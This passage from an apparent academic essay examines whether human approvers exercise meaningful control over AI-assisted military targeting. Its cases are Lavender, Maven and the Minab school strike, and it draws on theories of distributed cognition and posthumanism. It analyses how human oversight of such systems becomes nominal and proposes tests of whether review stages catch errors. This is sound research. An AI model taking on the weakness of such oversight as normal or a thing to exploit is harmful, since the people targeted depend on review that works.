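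If this is accurate, the review could catch a mistake only when the target was a woman, because the officers assumed that the armed groups' fighters were men. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass the check every time. In the terms used earlier, *d* would depend almost entirely on how many of the wrongly marked people were women.

The Israeli military rejected the report, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that an attack would be lawful. By this account, the 20 seconds could be at most one step in a longer review. Some later reporting also disputes that operators had only seconds.

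These accounts could be partly reconciled if written procedures required an independent check and some units skipped it under pressure, but no public evidence settles the matter. The error rate is also uncertain because nobody has published the sample behind it or explained what counted as a correct match, so it can't be treated as a measured rate of wrong attacks. The figure of 37,000 refers only to people Lavender allegedly marked, not to the number attacked.

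The Gospel, a related Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged using it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 in a day. At that rate, people have far more nominations to review, but the figures don't show how well anyone reviewed them.

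### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They relied heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to attack, including which munitions to use.

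Reports differ on how large a role software played in choosing the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reporting that Anthropic's Claude model, used in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. Both reports could be true if the software ranked targets from existing lists.

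Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, acknowledged that US forces used advanced AI tools to help pick targets but insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. His statement indicates that there was a human in the loop but doesn't describe what information the approvers had.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long each approver had, because staff can review many targets at once and can approve fixed targets before the war starts. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally check these fixed targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. There is better evidence that preparation sped up. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, according to people familiar with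 the Pentagon's review, much of the work on target lists took minutes with Maven but could take hours in earlier conflicts.

How much checking Maven needs also depends partly on how well it recognises objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Palantir may have improved the system since then, and these figures would not explain the war's best-known mistake, in which the building was where the planners expected but was no longer military.

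### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That article summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which is the most detailed account so far of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials.

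Out-of-date intelligence is the best-established cause. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, and satellite images later showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

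In 2019, an American analyst recorded the changes in a digital system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff looked at the building again in later years but did not update the main database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. A person reviewing the target in 2026 could therefore have read everything in that database and found no mention of a school.

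The reports about the imagery seem inconsistent. Targeting officials reportedly used satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school, yet pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Either the officials' pictures were older than reported, so the reviewers lacked evidence of a school, or the pictures did show signs of one and nobody recognised them. Any judgement of the reviewers depends on which of these happened.

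Review failed as well. The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less, and none of their members examined the Minab site before the strike. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anybody did. A reviewer who saw only the old images would have had little reason to ask. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the use of outdated intelligence shows that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, the duty set out in Article 57.

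Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

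Albergotti draws the opposite lesson from the strike, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. This is plausible if the software has access to those listings or to recent images, but software that reads only the targeting database would repeat the database's mistake, as the people did. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has already found some anomalies. Such a function could help human reviewers catch more mistakes.

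Several important facts are still unknown:

- whether Maven or Claude nominated the school building, ranked it, or only displayed an entry that analysts had already made
- who gave the final approval, what that person saw and for how long
- whether approvers rejected any other targets that day, and for what reasons

Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials, and many of those involved have reasons to shift the blame. Military officers may prefer to blame software, companies to blame data, and supporters of AI to blame analysts. In July 2026, more than 120 days after the school strike in Iran, the US government had neither published the inquiry's findings nor directly accepted responsibility (Associated Press, 2026). CNN reported that month that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike (summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence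 review into Iran school strike*).

### Where approval was nominal and where it was only wrong

In the table, the last column judges only whether the approver had control over the target's identity.

| Case | What the approver could see | Time to decide | Could the approver refuse? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | About a minute | Yes, though training discouraged it | Close to nominal |
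| F-18, 2003 | A false missile track | Not reported | Yes, but the director did not realise that his order would fire a missile | Nominal |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Correct radar data, and a false report from the crew | About four minutes | Yes, and another captain with the same data held fire | Substantive but wrong |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Disputed | 20 seconds, according to one officer; the military says that analysts examine each target independently | Disputed | Public record cannot tell |
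| Minab, 2026 | Probably an outdated database entry and old images | Unknown | Presumably | Public record cannot tell |

The Tornado case is the clearest support for the critics' third premise, that approvers often lack the means to check. The Patriot crew had permission to hold fire, but little on their screen could have given them a reason to. The case also shows that human control can be nominal even when the system isn't opaque in the modern sense. People had written the Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile, and an engineer could have read them and seen that they were too broad, but the crew had neither the time nor the training to do so.

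More time would have helped the Tornado crew, because the track's label would probably have changed. It might also have helped Rogers, since the Sides identified the airliner just as his missiles were launching. But at Minab the United States had years to correct the entry, and an extra hour would have helped the final approver only if she had searched outside the targeting database. A minimum time for each review would therefore prevent some of these mistakes but not others.

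The Vincennes case shows why better evidence may not be enough. The correct altitude was on a display aboard the ship, but no one who doubted the report looked at it in time. Giving every approver an independent source would have changed little in that case unless someone had also been assigned to check it.

Minab might move to another row if the Pentagon published more. Central Command could disclose which files the reviewers opened, how recent the images were and how many of the first day's targets they rejected. If they rejected none of more than 1,000, that would be a reason to doubt the review. Even if they rejected 50, readers would still need to know whether those were worse targets than the ones they approved.

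## Targeting as distributed cognition

The analyst who recorded the changes at Minab did so outside the main targeting database, so it is hard to say whether the United States "knew" about the school before the attack. Somebody working for it had the information, but the people who approved the strike probably did not.

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people, tools and procedures, and not only a single mind, can perceive, remember and decide. On this view, understanding a targeting decision requires examining both what the approver knew and how information moved, or failed to move, through the system.

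### How a ship's crew fixes its position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this view by studying navigation in the US Navy. Hutchins (1995) traces his book *Cognition in the Wild* to a day in November 1980 that he spent on the bridge of a ship arriving in Seattle from the Pacific. He was aboard to study how the crew ran the steam engines.

Near land, a crew has to mark the ship's position on a chart every few minutes. On the warship that Hutchins calls the Palau, a team of up to ten people usually did it every three minutes, like this:

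1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an instrument that shows the compass bearing of each.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and reads them aloud.
3. A plotter draws each bearing on the chart as a line through its landmark. The ship is where the lines cross.

Hutchins argues that a ship's navigation team has cognitive properties that differ from those of its members. The sailor who takes a bearing on a lighthouse doesn't know where the ship is. The plotter works out the position from bearings that others took. Surveyors did part of the work years earlier, when they measured the coast and put the lighthouse on the chart.

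One such property is that the team can notice a mistake that no member has noticed. Any two lines that are not parallel cross, so two bearings give a position even if a sailor has misread one of them. The third bearing checks that position. If a lighthouse is two nautical miles away and the sailor's reading is five degrees off, the line will miss the ship by about 320 metres. The three lines will then usually form a triangle instead of meeting at a point, and the plotter will see that something is wrong.

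The check fails if all three lines share an error. If the chart shows every landmark 300 metres too far east, the lines still meet neatly, but 300 metres east of the ship. Nobody on the team has made a mistake, and repeating the procedure gives the same wrong answer.

### How a target gets onto the list

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, studied military targeting in a similar way. For research that the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned, she spoke to more than 50 practitioners, took targeting courses and observed exercises. Her *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes NATO's process as a cycle of six phases. Staff select targets mainly in the second phase, target development, before anyone has assigned a weapon. The sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess comes only in the fifth. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff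 do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

Suppose the captain's headquarters now wants to attack the barn beside the farmhouse, because it believes that the enemy keeps launchers there. The table follows the proposal in simplified form. (NATO uses "nomination" for one late step, when the air, land, maritime or special operations command formally puts a target forward. Here it means the whole proposal.)

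| Step | What it adds | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Video of lorries entering the barn | Somebody's decision to film this farm |
| Label | "Mobile rocket launcher" | The video, and the examples that people labelled in training |
| Database entry | "Launcher store", with coordinates | The label |
| Analyst | The barn's place in the enemy's missile force, and a reason to attack it | The entry, and entries for other sites |
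| Vetting staff | A check that the intelligence is correct and the barn is used as described | Fresh intelligence, or the same files |
| Lawyer and other advisers | A view on legality, civilian harm and political risk | The vetted description |
| Commander | Approval, rejection or a decision to wait for more intelligence | The advisers' briefing |

As on the ship, no one person holds the whole computation. The lawyer can be right that a launcher store is a lawful target and still be wrong about this barn. The commander may never see the video. Vetting serves as the third bearing because someone has to ask at that step whether the intelligence is correct. But if vetting staff consult only the database entry, they have no independent check on it, like a plotter who redraws the first line and finds that it matches.

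A target can also change, unlike a lighthouse. In Ekelhof's example, fighters use a hospital as a command centre and then leave, and within a week local people have begun to return. Analysing a whole system of targets can take months, so a file that was correct when an analyst wrote it can be wrong by the time the commander reads it.

### Who decides what counts as a target

Unlike "lighthouse" on a ship's bridge, "combatant" and "suspicious vehicle" have no agreed meaning. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology, has written extensively about who decides what these categories mean. Her field, science and technology studies, examines how technical systems and social arrangements shape each other.

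Suchman is not applying Hutchins's work. In Gross and Suchman's *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021), she says she was never directly engaged with cognition in the way he was, and thought about people and machines "much more relationally". Hutchins shows how a team computes an answer to a question that is already clear, while Suchman is more interested in how people, machines and institutions come to define a threat, and in how their relations with one another shape what each can do.

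Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* argues that claims about accurate weapons confuse two relations, one between the weapon and the designated object and another between that object and the legal idea of a legitimate target. A missile that lands within a metre of its coordinates is accurate in the first sense even if the coordinates belong to a school. Suchman's main example is Project Maven in its early form, as software for labelling drone footage.

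People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to build Maven's first training set. Suchman asks what those categories were, and what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of the project. If the labellers had marked every truck carrying several young men as an enemy vehicle, a classifier trained on their work would do the same. Developers who tested it on images labelled by the same people might find no errors, because they would be comparing its output with the labellers' judgments, not with the facts. An officer would later see "enemy vehicle" on her screen as if it were an observation.

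Little is public about Maven's categories, so this danger is a reason to ask for them, not evidence that they were bad. The danger also depends on the category. Labellers will seldom disagree about what counts as a "building", but labelling someone a "militant" requires judging what that person has done or intends to do.

People had trouble with such categories before Maven existed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 3,341 deaths in US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. As Suchman reports the figures, it identified 52 of the dead as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. It listed the remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, as "other". These people may or may not have been civilians, so for most of the dead, there is no public answer to whether the strike hit the right person.

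Suchman also draws on Jon Lindsay, who served with a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and wrote an ethnographic account of how it generated targets. In her summary, the task force's procedures reinforced its narrow view of the province and its preference for "direct action" over dealing with the local people who mattered. This could happen because a unit ordered to produce targets collects information about suspects, so its files fill up with suspects and seem to confirm that the province is full of them. Lindsay describes only one unit, but his account is a reason not to assume that more information makes a headquarters better informed.

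### The testimony to the UN talks

In 2016 Suchman argued before the states at the CCW in Geneva that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the principle of distinction when their targets are people, or buildings and vehicles with people in them. She restates the testimony in *Il/legal War* (2025), her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The argument has four steps:

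1. An attacker has to distinguish combatants from civilians, and people who pose an imminent threat from those who are wounded or surrendering.
2. A sensor can detect a human body, but the law gives no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as somebody who is not a combatant, and many fighters wear no uniform.
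3. People can follow such a rule because they judge how it applies in situations that its authors could not foresee. Nobody can write that judgment out in advance as code.
4. Autonomous weapons that select such targets therefore violate the law, and states should prohibit them.

She supports the third step with a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, during the dispute over the US missile defence programme. Software can meet its specification and still fail because the specification doesn't fit the situation. Simulated tests can show that the software meets its specification. But engineers would have to try the system repeatedly in conditions like those of real use to show that the specification fits, which is not possible with a complex weapon whose mistakes kill people.

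Machine learning does not need a written definition. Nobody wrote one for the captain's software, which may still recognise launchers well. Suchman answers this objection in a note, saying that learning systems still depend on the datasets available to them, but her work on Maven suggests a better answer, that somebody has to label the examples. An expert can settle a doubtful case of a launcher by inspecting the vehicle, but experts might disagree about whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities even when they have all the facts. The classifier would then learn whichever answer the labellers preferred.

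Suchman's testimony does not compare machines with soldiers, who also misidentify people, and she accepts that the judgment is becoming harder for soldiers too. Her argument therefore gives stronger support for doubting that a machine can apply the legal category than for predicting that it would make more mistakes than a soldier.

### Autonomy as a property of the arrangement

The testimony treats the human capacity to judge as something that machines lack. But human judgment also depends on circumstances. Suchman and Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, argue that autonomy is not a capacity that a person or a machine has alone. Particular arrangements of people and technologies make particular actions possible. (They open with a quotation from the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, whose posthumanist ideas also influenced Suchman's later work.)

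The captain, for example, can refuse a nomination for good reasons only when she has a drone over the farm, an hour to spare and a superior who welcomes questions. She is the same officer with the same training in either case, so neither a description of her abilities nor one of the software would show whether she can refuse for good reasons.

Ingvild Bode, who studied air-defence systems with Watts, uses the related idea of distributed agency, meaning that what happens in human-machine work arises from the interaction and nobody can divide it cleanly between human and machine. The 2003 Patriot launch that killed the F-18 pilot fits this description, because firing the missile required both the tactical director's order and the batteries' automatic mode.

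None of this implies that responsibility disappears. Suchman and Weber ask which arrangements leave people able to take responsibility and answer for what they do. A headquarters can make people more or less able to do this by changing its staffing, software or deadlines.

### False targets without AI

In 2010 US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in an airstrike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. The strike, seven years before Project Maven began, is one of the most closely studied cases of many people jointly misidentifying a target. Investigators had a transcript of the radio traffic and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times later obtained under freedom of information law.

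The geographer Derek Gregory attributes the mistake to what Suchman, summarising his analysis, calls a "highly distributed, fragile and noisy network" that connected air and ground forces. Its members were trying to positively identify a threat to American troops. Gregory argues that drone video makes distant viewers feel close to those troops, while the actions of everyone else in the picture remain foreign to them. Hussain, whom Suchman also cites, points out that drone crews hear no sound from the ground but hear constant talk from analysts and observers on their own side.

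In such a network, a person's interpretation can come back to them looking like confirmation. Suppose the ground force says it expects an attack. The drone crew, watching a group of men it cannot identify, reports possible fighters. Analysts who have heard both messages look at the same video and agree. The ground commander now has three reports that agree, but unlike a plotter's three bearings, they all rest on one ambiguous video and his own expectation.

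An attack in Baghdad in July 2007 shows how a mistake can pass from one person to the next in a few words. The main source is the video from a US Apache helicopter, which Chelsea Manning leaked and WikiLeaks published. *Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017) combines it with the testimony of Ethan McCord, a soldier in a nearby patrol.

The helicopter crew saw a group of men near a square and mistook the cameras on two Reuters journalists' shoulders for weapons. The crew had some reason for concern. McCord thought other men in the video were carrying a rifle and a rocket-propelled grenade launcher, which could have brought the helicopter down, and his patrol was close by. The crew asked their commander for permission to engage, received it and fired.

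A van then stopped, and several evidently unarmed people began to lift a wounded man into it. The crew reported the van, which was blue, as a black vehicle of a type associated with insurgents, "possibly picking up bodies and weapons". After this report they got permission to fire again, and killed the driver and wounded his two children.

The commander was in the loop for both attacks, and the crew had to wait for his approval before the second. If he had only their description, he could not have known that the people at the van were unarmed, because the crew left that out. The crew could see them but had already decided what kind of event they were watching. Reuters could have explained the cameras, but it was not part of the network. McCord reached the children only after the attack.

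These cases support the critics of the human in the loop by showing that several people can be involved in an attack without any of them providing an independent check. But no software nominated these targets, which poses a problem for the same critics, because it suggests that replacing the software with people would not by itself restore control.

### Whether control is absent or spread out

If no single person decides on a target, it seems to follow that no single approver can control the decision. By the time the captain sees a nomination, other people and machines have determined where to point the sensor, which categories to use and which files to attach, and her decision depends on that work.

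The conclusion is a little too strong. An attack can have many contributors and still have a last point at which somebody can stop it. Distributing the work of targeting removes the captain's control over the target's identity only when all her information comes through the same chain.

Ekelhof draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. On the ICRC's blog, she describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Staff have approved the target before take-off, and the estimated risk to civilians is low. The pilot flies to the release area and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer suggests the moment. The satellite-guided bomb then steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or makes a legal assessment.

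Before a pilot bombs a compound, analysts, lawyers, planners and a commander have all made decisions about it. Ekelhof calls the result "distributed control". She thinks the moment of release, when the pilot looks much like someone pressing a button because a light came on, is the wrong place to look for human control. Armed forces have worked like this for decades, so a standard that considers only the operator would misdescribe ordinary bombing as well as autonomous weapons.

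She could be right even if the final approver contributes nothing. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Vetting staff reject 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. Of those that remain, the lawyer and other advisers reject 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The commander has no new information and rejects 5 per cent of each.

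| After this stage | Wrong nominations left | Right nominations left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Vetting | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Advisers | 28 | 812 | 3.3% |
| Commander | 27 | 772 | 3.3% |

The commander has only nominal control over target identification, but the organisation has removed about three-quarters of the mistakes. A government describing this process honestly would defend it by pointing to the vetting staff rather than the commander's signature.

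The result depends on each stage having its own evidence. If the advisers see only the record that vetting has passed, the error rate may stay at 4.5 per cent. If vetting relies on the original database entry, the rate stays at 10 per cent, however many people sign. Spreading a decision can even make things worse, because each person has a reason to think that somebody else has checked, as when the pilot trusts validators who may be relying on a file.

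Ekelhof recognises that distributed control has limits. She warns that a decision at one link limits what people further down the chain can do, and that software which selects the data they see may influence targeting as much as a weapon does. Careless use of such software could lead to an "unacceptable loss of control". Her F-16 case is also favourable because staff had time to prepare the target. The captain's lorry, by contrast, turned up that day, and a compressed process leaves less time for the stages that make distributed control plausible.

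Suchman also wants to look beyond the operator. NATO's process starts with political guidance from its member states, which approve broad sets of targets, but in *Il/legal War* Suchman starts earlier, by asking who controls the decision to fight at all. Her example is Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who in 2003 leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates before a vote on invading Iraq. The invasion went ahead despite the leak and mass protests. For Suchman, meaningful human control should include democratic control over the start of a war, and perhaps a refusal to use a weapon at all if the war is illegal.

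This question is important, but it is separate from how well targets are identified. A country could start an illegal war and identify every target correctly, or fight a lawful one with a useless vetting process. Parliamentary control over the war would not have helped the captain find out what was in the lorry.

### What evidence would decide between them

Ekelhof's interviews and observations show that many people take part in selecting a target, but not how many mistakes those people catch. That number would distinguish distributed control from a series of sign-offs.

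An armed force could measure this by extending the exercise for single reviewers to the whole process. It would put false records into a training copy of the targeting database, such as a clinic entered as a fuel depot, and count how many each stage rejects. If vetting removes most of the false records and later stages remove more, Ekelhof's inference is right for that headquarters. If false records reach the end as often as true ones, the stages together provide no control over target identity. Running the exercise with and without the software, and for planned and urgent targets, would show whether speed or automation weakens the checks.

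Access logs from real operations would provide a second kind of evidence, since they could show whether vetting staff opened any source that the original analyst had not used. If the staff rarely did, several approvals should count as little more than one.

A third test would copy the failure at Minab. The organisers would leave the main database entry unchanged and put a correction in a separate system, as the analyst did in 2019. They would then measure how long the correction took to reach someone who could stop the attack.

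## Posthumanist accounts of control

The proposed test of how long a correction takes to travel assumes that the final approver could control an attack if the right facts reached her in time. Posthumanists in this debate question that assumption because they reject the idea of a self-contained human who stands outside technology and steers it. On their account, the screen, the queue and the captain's training help to form her judgment, so she doesn't arrive with a finished judgment and then use the software well or badly.

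Posthumanism differs from transhumanism, which aims to improve people through technology, perhaps until they are no longer biological. A transhumanist might offer the captain a brain implant so that she could review targets faster, but would still picture her as a human in charge of her tools. Posthumanists also don't have to believe that machines are persons, since the captain's classifier can shape what she does without having experiences, rights or duties.

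### Hayles on cognition without awareness

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles separates cognition from conscious thought. *Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2016) defines cognition broadly as using information to make choices within contexts. The captain's classifier meets this definition when it labels a vehicle "launcher" rather than "lorry". So does the part of the captain's brain that picks out a vehicle's shape before she is aware of seeing it. Hayles calls such processing nonconscious cognition.

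Her term "cognitive assemblage" means a shifting arrangement of humans and technical systems that together interpret information and act on it. In the attack on the lorry, a camera turns light into data, the classifier labels the data, and another program puts the lorry at the top of the queue. The captain's eye goes to the coloured box before she has read it. She then thinks consciously, perhaps about the farmhouse, and presses Approve. She does deliberate, but late, and about information that the software and her own perception have already interpreted.

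This resembles Hutchins's account of the navigation team, but Hayles also counts some of what the machines do as cognition in its own right, and she divides the captain's mental processes into those the captain can examine and those she can't. In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles warns against treating an assemblage as "an amorphous blob". An investigator could still ask which program ranked the lorry first and what data it had.

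Hayles also explains why people in such arrangements feel independent. One of her essays, summarised on the course page *Section IX*, describes people at a conference in Dubai who take notes on networked devices and believe they are acting autonomously. The network works so smoothly that they forget they depend on it. Likewise, the captain might feel more in charge when her software runs well than when it keeps freezing, even though she depends on it more.

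C21's *N Katherine Hayles*, an attendee's account of one of Hayles's lectures, concludes from her examples that drone swarms and similar self-regulating technologies should be under scrutiny, but also that such technologies have greatly improved parts of people's lives. Swarms are a hard case for any theory of control because each drone adjusts to its neighbours, and the movement of the whole can emerge without anyone having planned it. Hälterlein (2025) reports in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that critics have discussed swarms as weapons that would undermine meaningful human control.

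In an interview for Right Click Save's *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles called it a "disastrous mistake" to think that human agency is the only agency at work in these assemblages. This is easy to accept as a claim about influence, since the classifier's output changes what the captain does. But we can call the output a "choice" without knowing whether the label is right, or whether anyone in the assemblage would notice if it were wrong.

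### Barad and Amoore on how people and software form each other

The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad goes further than Hayles, starting from Niels Bohr's work on measurement in quantum physics. An apparatus with fixed parts can measure an electron's position and one with movable parts can measure its momentum, but no apparatus can measure both exactly at once. Bohr concluded that it makes no sense to talk of the electron's position apart from an arrangement for measuring it. Barad extends this idea to agents of all kinds, arguing that they become distinct from one another only through interacting, a process Barad calls "intra-action".

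Suppose that before the software arrived, the captain sent out patrols and questioned them when they returned. The software gives her a queue and two buttons, and this arrangement creates roles that did not exist before. It makes the captain an approver and the vehicle a nomination, and it leaves the driver out of the description.

Extending the argument from electrons to officers is an analogy, so quantum physics does not prove anything about how a headquarters works. The arrangement can determine whether anyone describes the lorry as a target, but not whether the lorry is carrying grain. If it could determine the cargo, no nomination would ever be wrong and there would be nothing to verify. Barad's position, which Barad calls a form of realism, does not require the arrangement to have that power.

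Louise Amoore, a political geographer, describes a similar process in software for security agencies. In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), quoted in Fitzgerald's *Death by Data* (2025), she writes that algorithms "decide, at least in part, which fallible inferences to surface on the screen". The captain can reject only what appears there. If the software shows her a lorry but not the wedding in the next field, she cannot weigh the danger to the guests.

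People also influence the software. Suppose engineers retrain the captain's system every month on the nominations that officers approved. Officers in a hurry have been approving lorries parked near barns, so the next version ranks such lorries higher. The officers then see more of them and come to expect launchers near barns. After a few rounds, an investigator could not cleanly separate the officers' bias from the software's, because each has helped to produce the other.

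Amoore also argues that security agencies have moved from acting on what is probable to acting on what is possible. A headquarters that fears a missile attack may want to see every vehicle with even a one-in-twenty chance of being a launcher. That rule is sensible for deciding where to point a camera, but it becomes dangerous if the same vehicle is later labelled "launcher" and shown above an Approve button with no sign of how weak the original suspicion was.

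### The 83 per cent label

In *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber (2024) give the most detailed application of posthumanist ideas to a weapon system. They examine a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a European network of aircraft, drones and software that was then due from about 2040. A German expert group, founded by Airbus and the Fraunhofer research organisation, had promised that the system would stay under the control of an "informed, aware, and accountable human operator", and the demonstrator is meant to show how this would work.

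In its scenario, drones search for enemy air defences. The screen shows an aerial view with two vehicles, one of which carries the label SA22, a Russian air-defence system, and a probability of 83 per cent. Red squares in an enlarged image mark a "cannon" and a "radar". There are green ticks beside the abbreviations for rules of engagement and signals intelligence, and the operator can press buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". This operator has much more to work with than the captain. Hälterlein and Weber still think that she lacks meaningful control, for several reasons:

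- **Checking uses up the time that the software saves.** An operator who investigates every vehicle loses most of the speed that justified the system, and one who doesn't has to trust it.
- **The explanation needs an explanation.** The red squares do not show how the software recognised a radar, or why the radar belongs to an SA22 and not to some other vehicle.
- **Somebody has to choose a threshold.** On a busy street the software could not usefully mark every vehicle, so it would show only those above some score.
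- **The number looks objective.** A figure like 83 per cent may make operators more inclined to defer.

Whoever sets the software's threshold decides which kind of mistake the operator is likely to make. In an invented example, a town contains 20 launchers and 180 ordinary lorries. With a threshold of 0.5, the software marks 19 launchers and 36 lorries, so the operator has 55 boxes to review, most of them wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, it marks 12 launchers and 4 lorries. Her review is much easier, but eight launchers are missing from her screen and she cannot tell.

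Hälterlein and Weber conclude that meaningful control is impossible unless armed forces give up the speed that automation brings. Their example supports this reasonably well, at least where the operator would have to do all the checking herself. They add that even then, real control "does not seem feasible", but their example is not enough to support this further claim. The operator could confirm the vehicle's identity with her own camera, just as the captain could with a drone. The tick for signals intelligence might also represent independent evidence, if another unit had intercepted the vehicle's radar. The tick alone would not show her what the unit intercepted or when, but a designer could let her open the record.

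Hälterlein and Weber share Suchman's posthumanist view that autonomy belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Their stronger conclusion depends on this premise. On this view, if "control" means control by a person who is separate from the machine, no interface could provide it.

### Which human the phrase has in mind

John Williams, an international relations scholar, thinks that people in this debate have argued about "meaningful" and "control" but neglected "human". In *Locating LAWS* (2021), he argues that both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons assume an idealised "meaningful human", a rational, rights-holding figure who reflects a Western, white and male archetype. *Double elevation* (2020), an article on the law of war, similarly notes that "the human" is the one element that nobody examines in a UN expert report's 2018 discussion of human control.

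Williams is most concerned about people in the places where armed forces are most likely to use autonomous weapons, many of whom have already lived under drones. They have the most experience of such weapons but no say in the standards, so they risk becoming what he calls "meaningless humans". He distinguishes this claim, which is about whose knowledge counts, from the question of whether the weapons are neocolonial.

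In the captain's case, the farmer knows whose lorry is under the trees because it comes every harvest. The targeting system registers him as at most a shape near a building. The procedure has no way to use his knowledge, even though he has exactly the independent evidence that the captain lacks. Telephoning him would be risky, because he might warn the enemy or lie to protect his property. But a force could collect local knowledge before the fighting, or investigate residents' reports after an attack and correct its files. Williams offers a research agenda and does not show how a standard written with people like the farmer would differ. His case suggests that such a standard might cover who could have corrected the label as well as who approved it.

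Feminist writers make a related point about gender. Emily Jones, whose work Williams cites, challenges the assumptions about gender in the debate on autonomous weapons. Lauren Wilcox has argued that drone warfare still sorts bodies by race and gender, despite its emphasis on data. The disputed account of Lavender would fit her argument. If the main human check was whether the target was male, the reviewer contributed little more than the prejudice that men are plausible militants.

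*Law's Ends* (Kendall, 2019) points out that European powers wrote much of the early law of war to restrain violence among themselves while they were dividing up colonies. Between the world wars, "civilians" mainly meant people caught in European conflicts, and colonised people who took no part in fighting were largely left out. This history is a reason to look at how approving officers apply today's rules, and to whom. It does not show that the rules themselves are defective, since they now protect civilians wherever they live.

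### Oversight as an illusion

Fitzgerald combines some of these ideas with Marx's account of abstraction, in which people and things in an economy are stripped of their particular circumstances so that they can be counted and exchanged. He thinks targeting works the same way. In the drone campaigns, American analysts used the word "selector" for a phone number or other identifier they were tracking. One source told the news site The Intercept that analysts could follow a selector for months before realising the phone belonged to the target's mother. A leaked Pentagon report found that nearly 90 per cent of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets, though not all of them were necessarily civilians.

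Fitzgerald regards human oversight of such systems as an "anthropocentric illusion". Companies and governments promise that a person will be accountable if something goes wrong, but the systems work at a speed and scale beyond human perception. His best evidence is an Israeli officer's statement to +972 Magazine that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

That statement supports Fitzgerald's description of the officer's role better than his explanation of it. If the officer did spend only 20 seconds on each target, he may have added nothing because he had no time. An analyst who had found out who was carrying the mother's phone would have understood the mistake immediately, so that case doesn't show that the system was beyond human understanding. Both cases are compatible with the simpler view that people could have checked but did not.

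### How this differs from the verification argument

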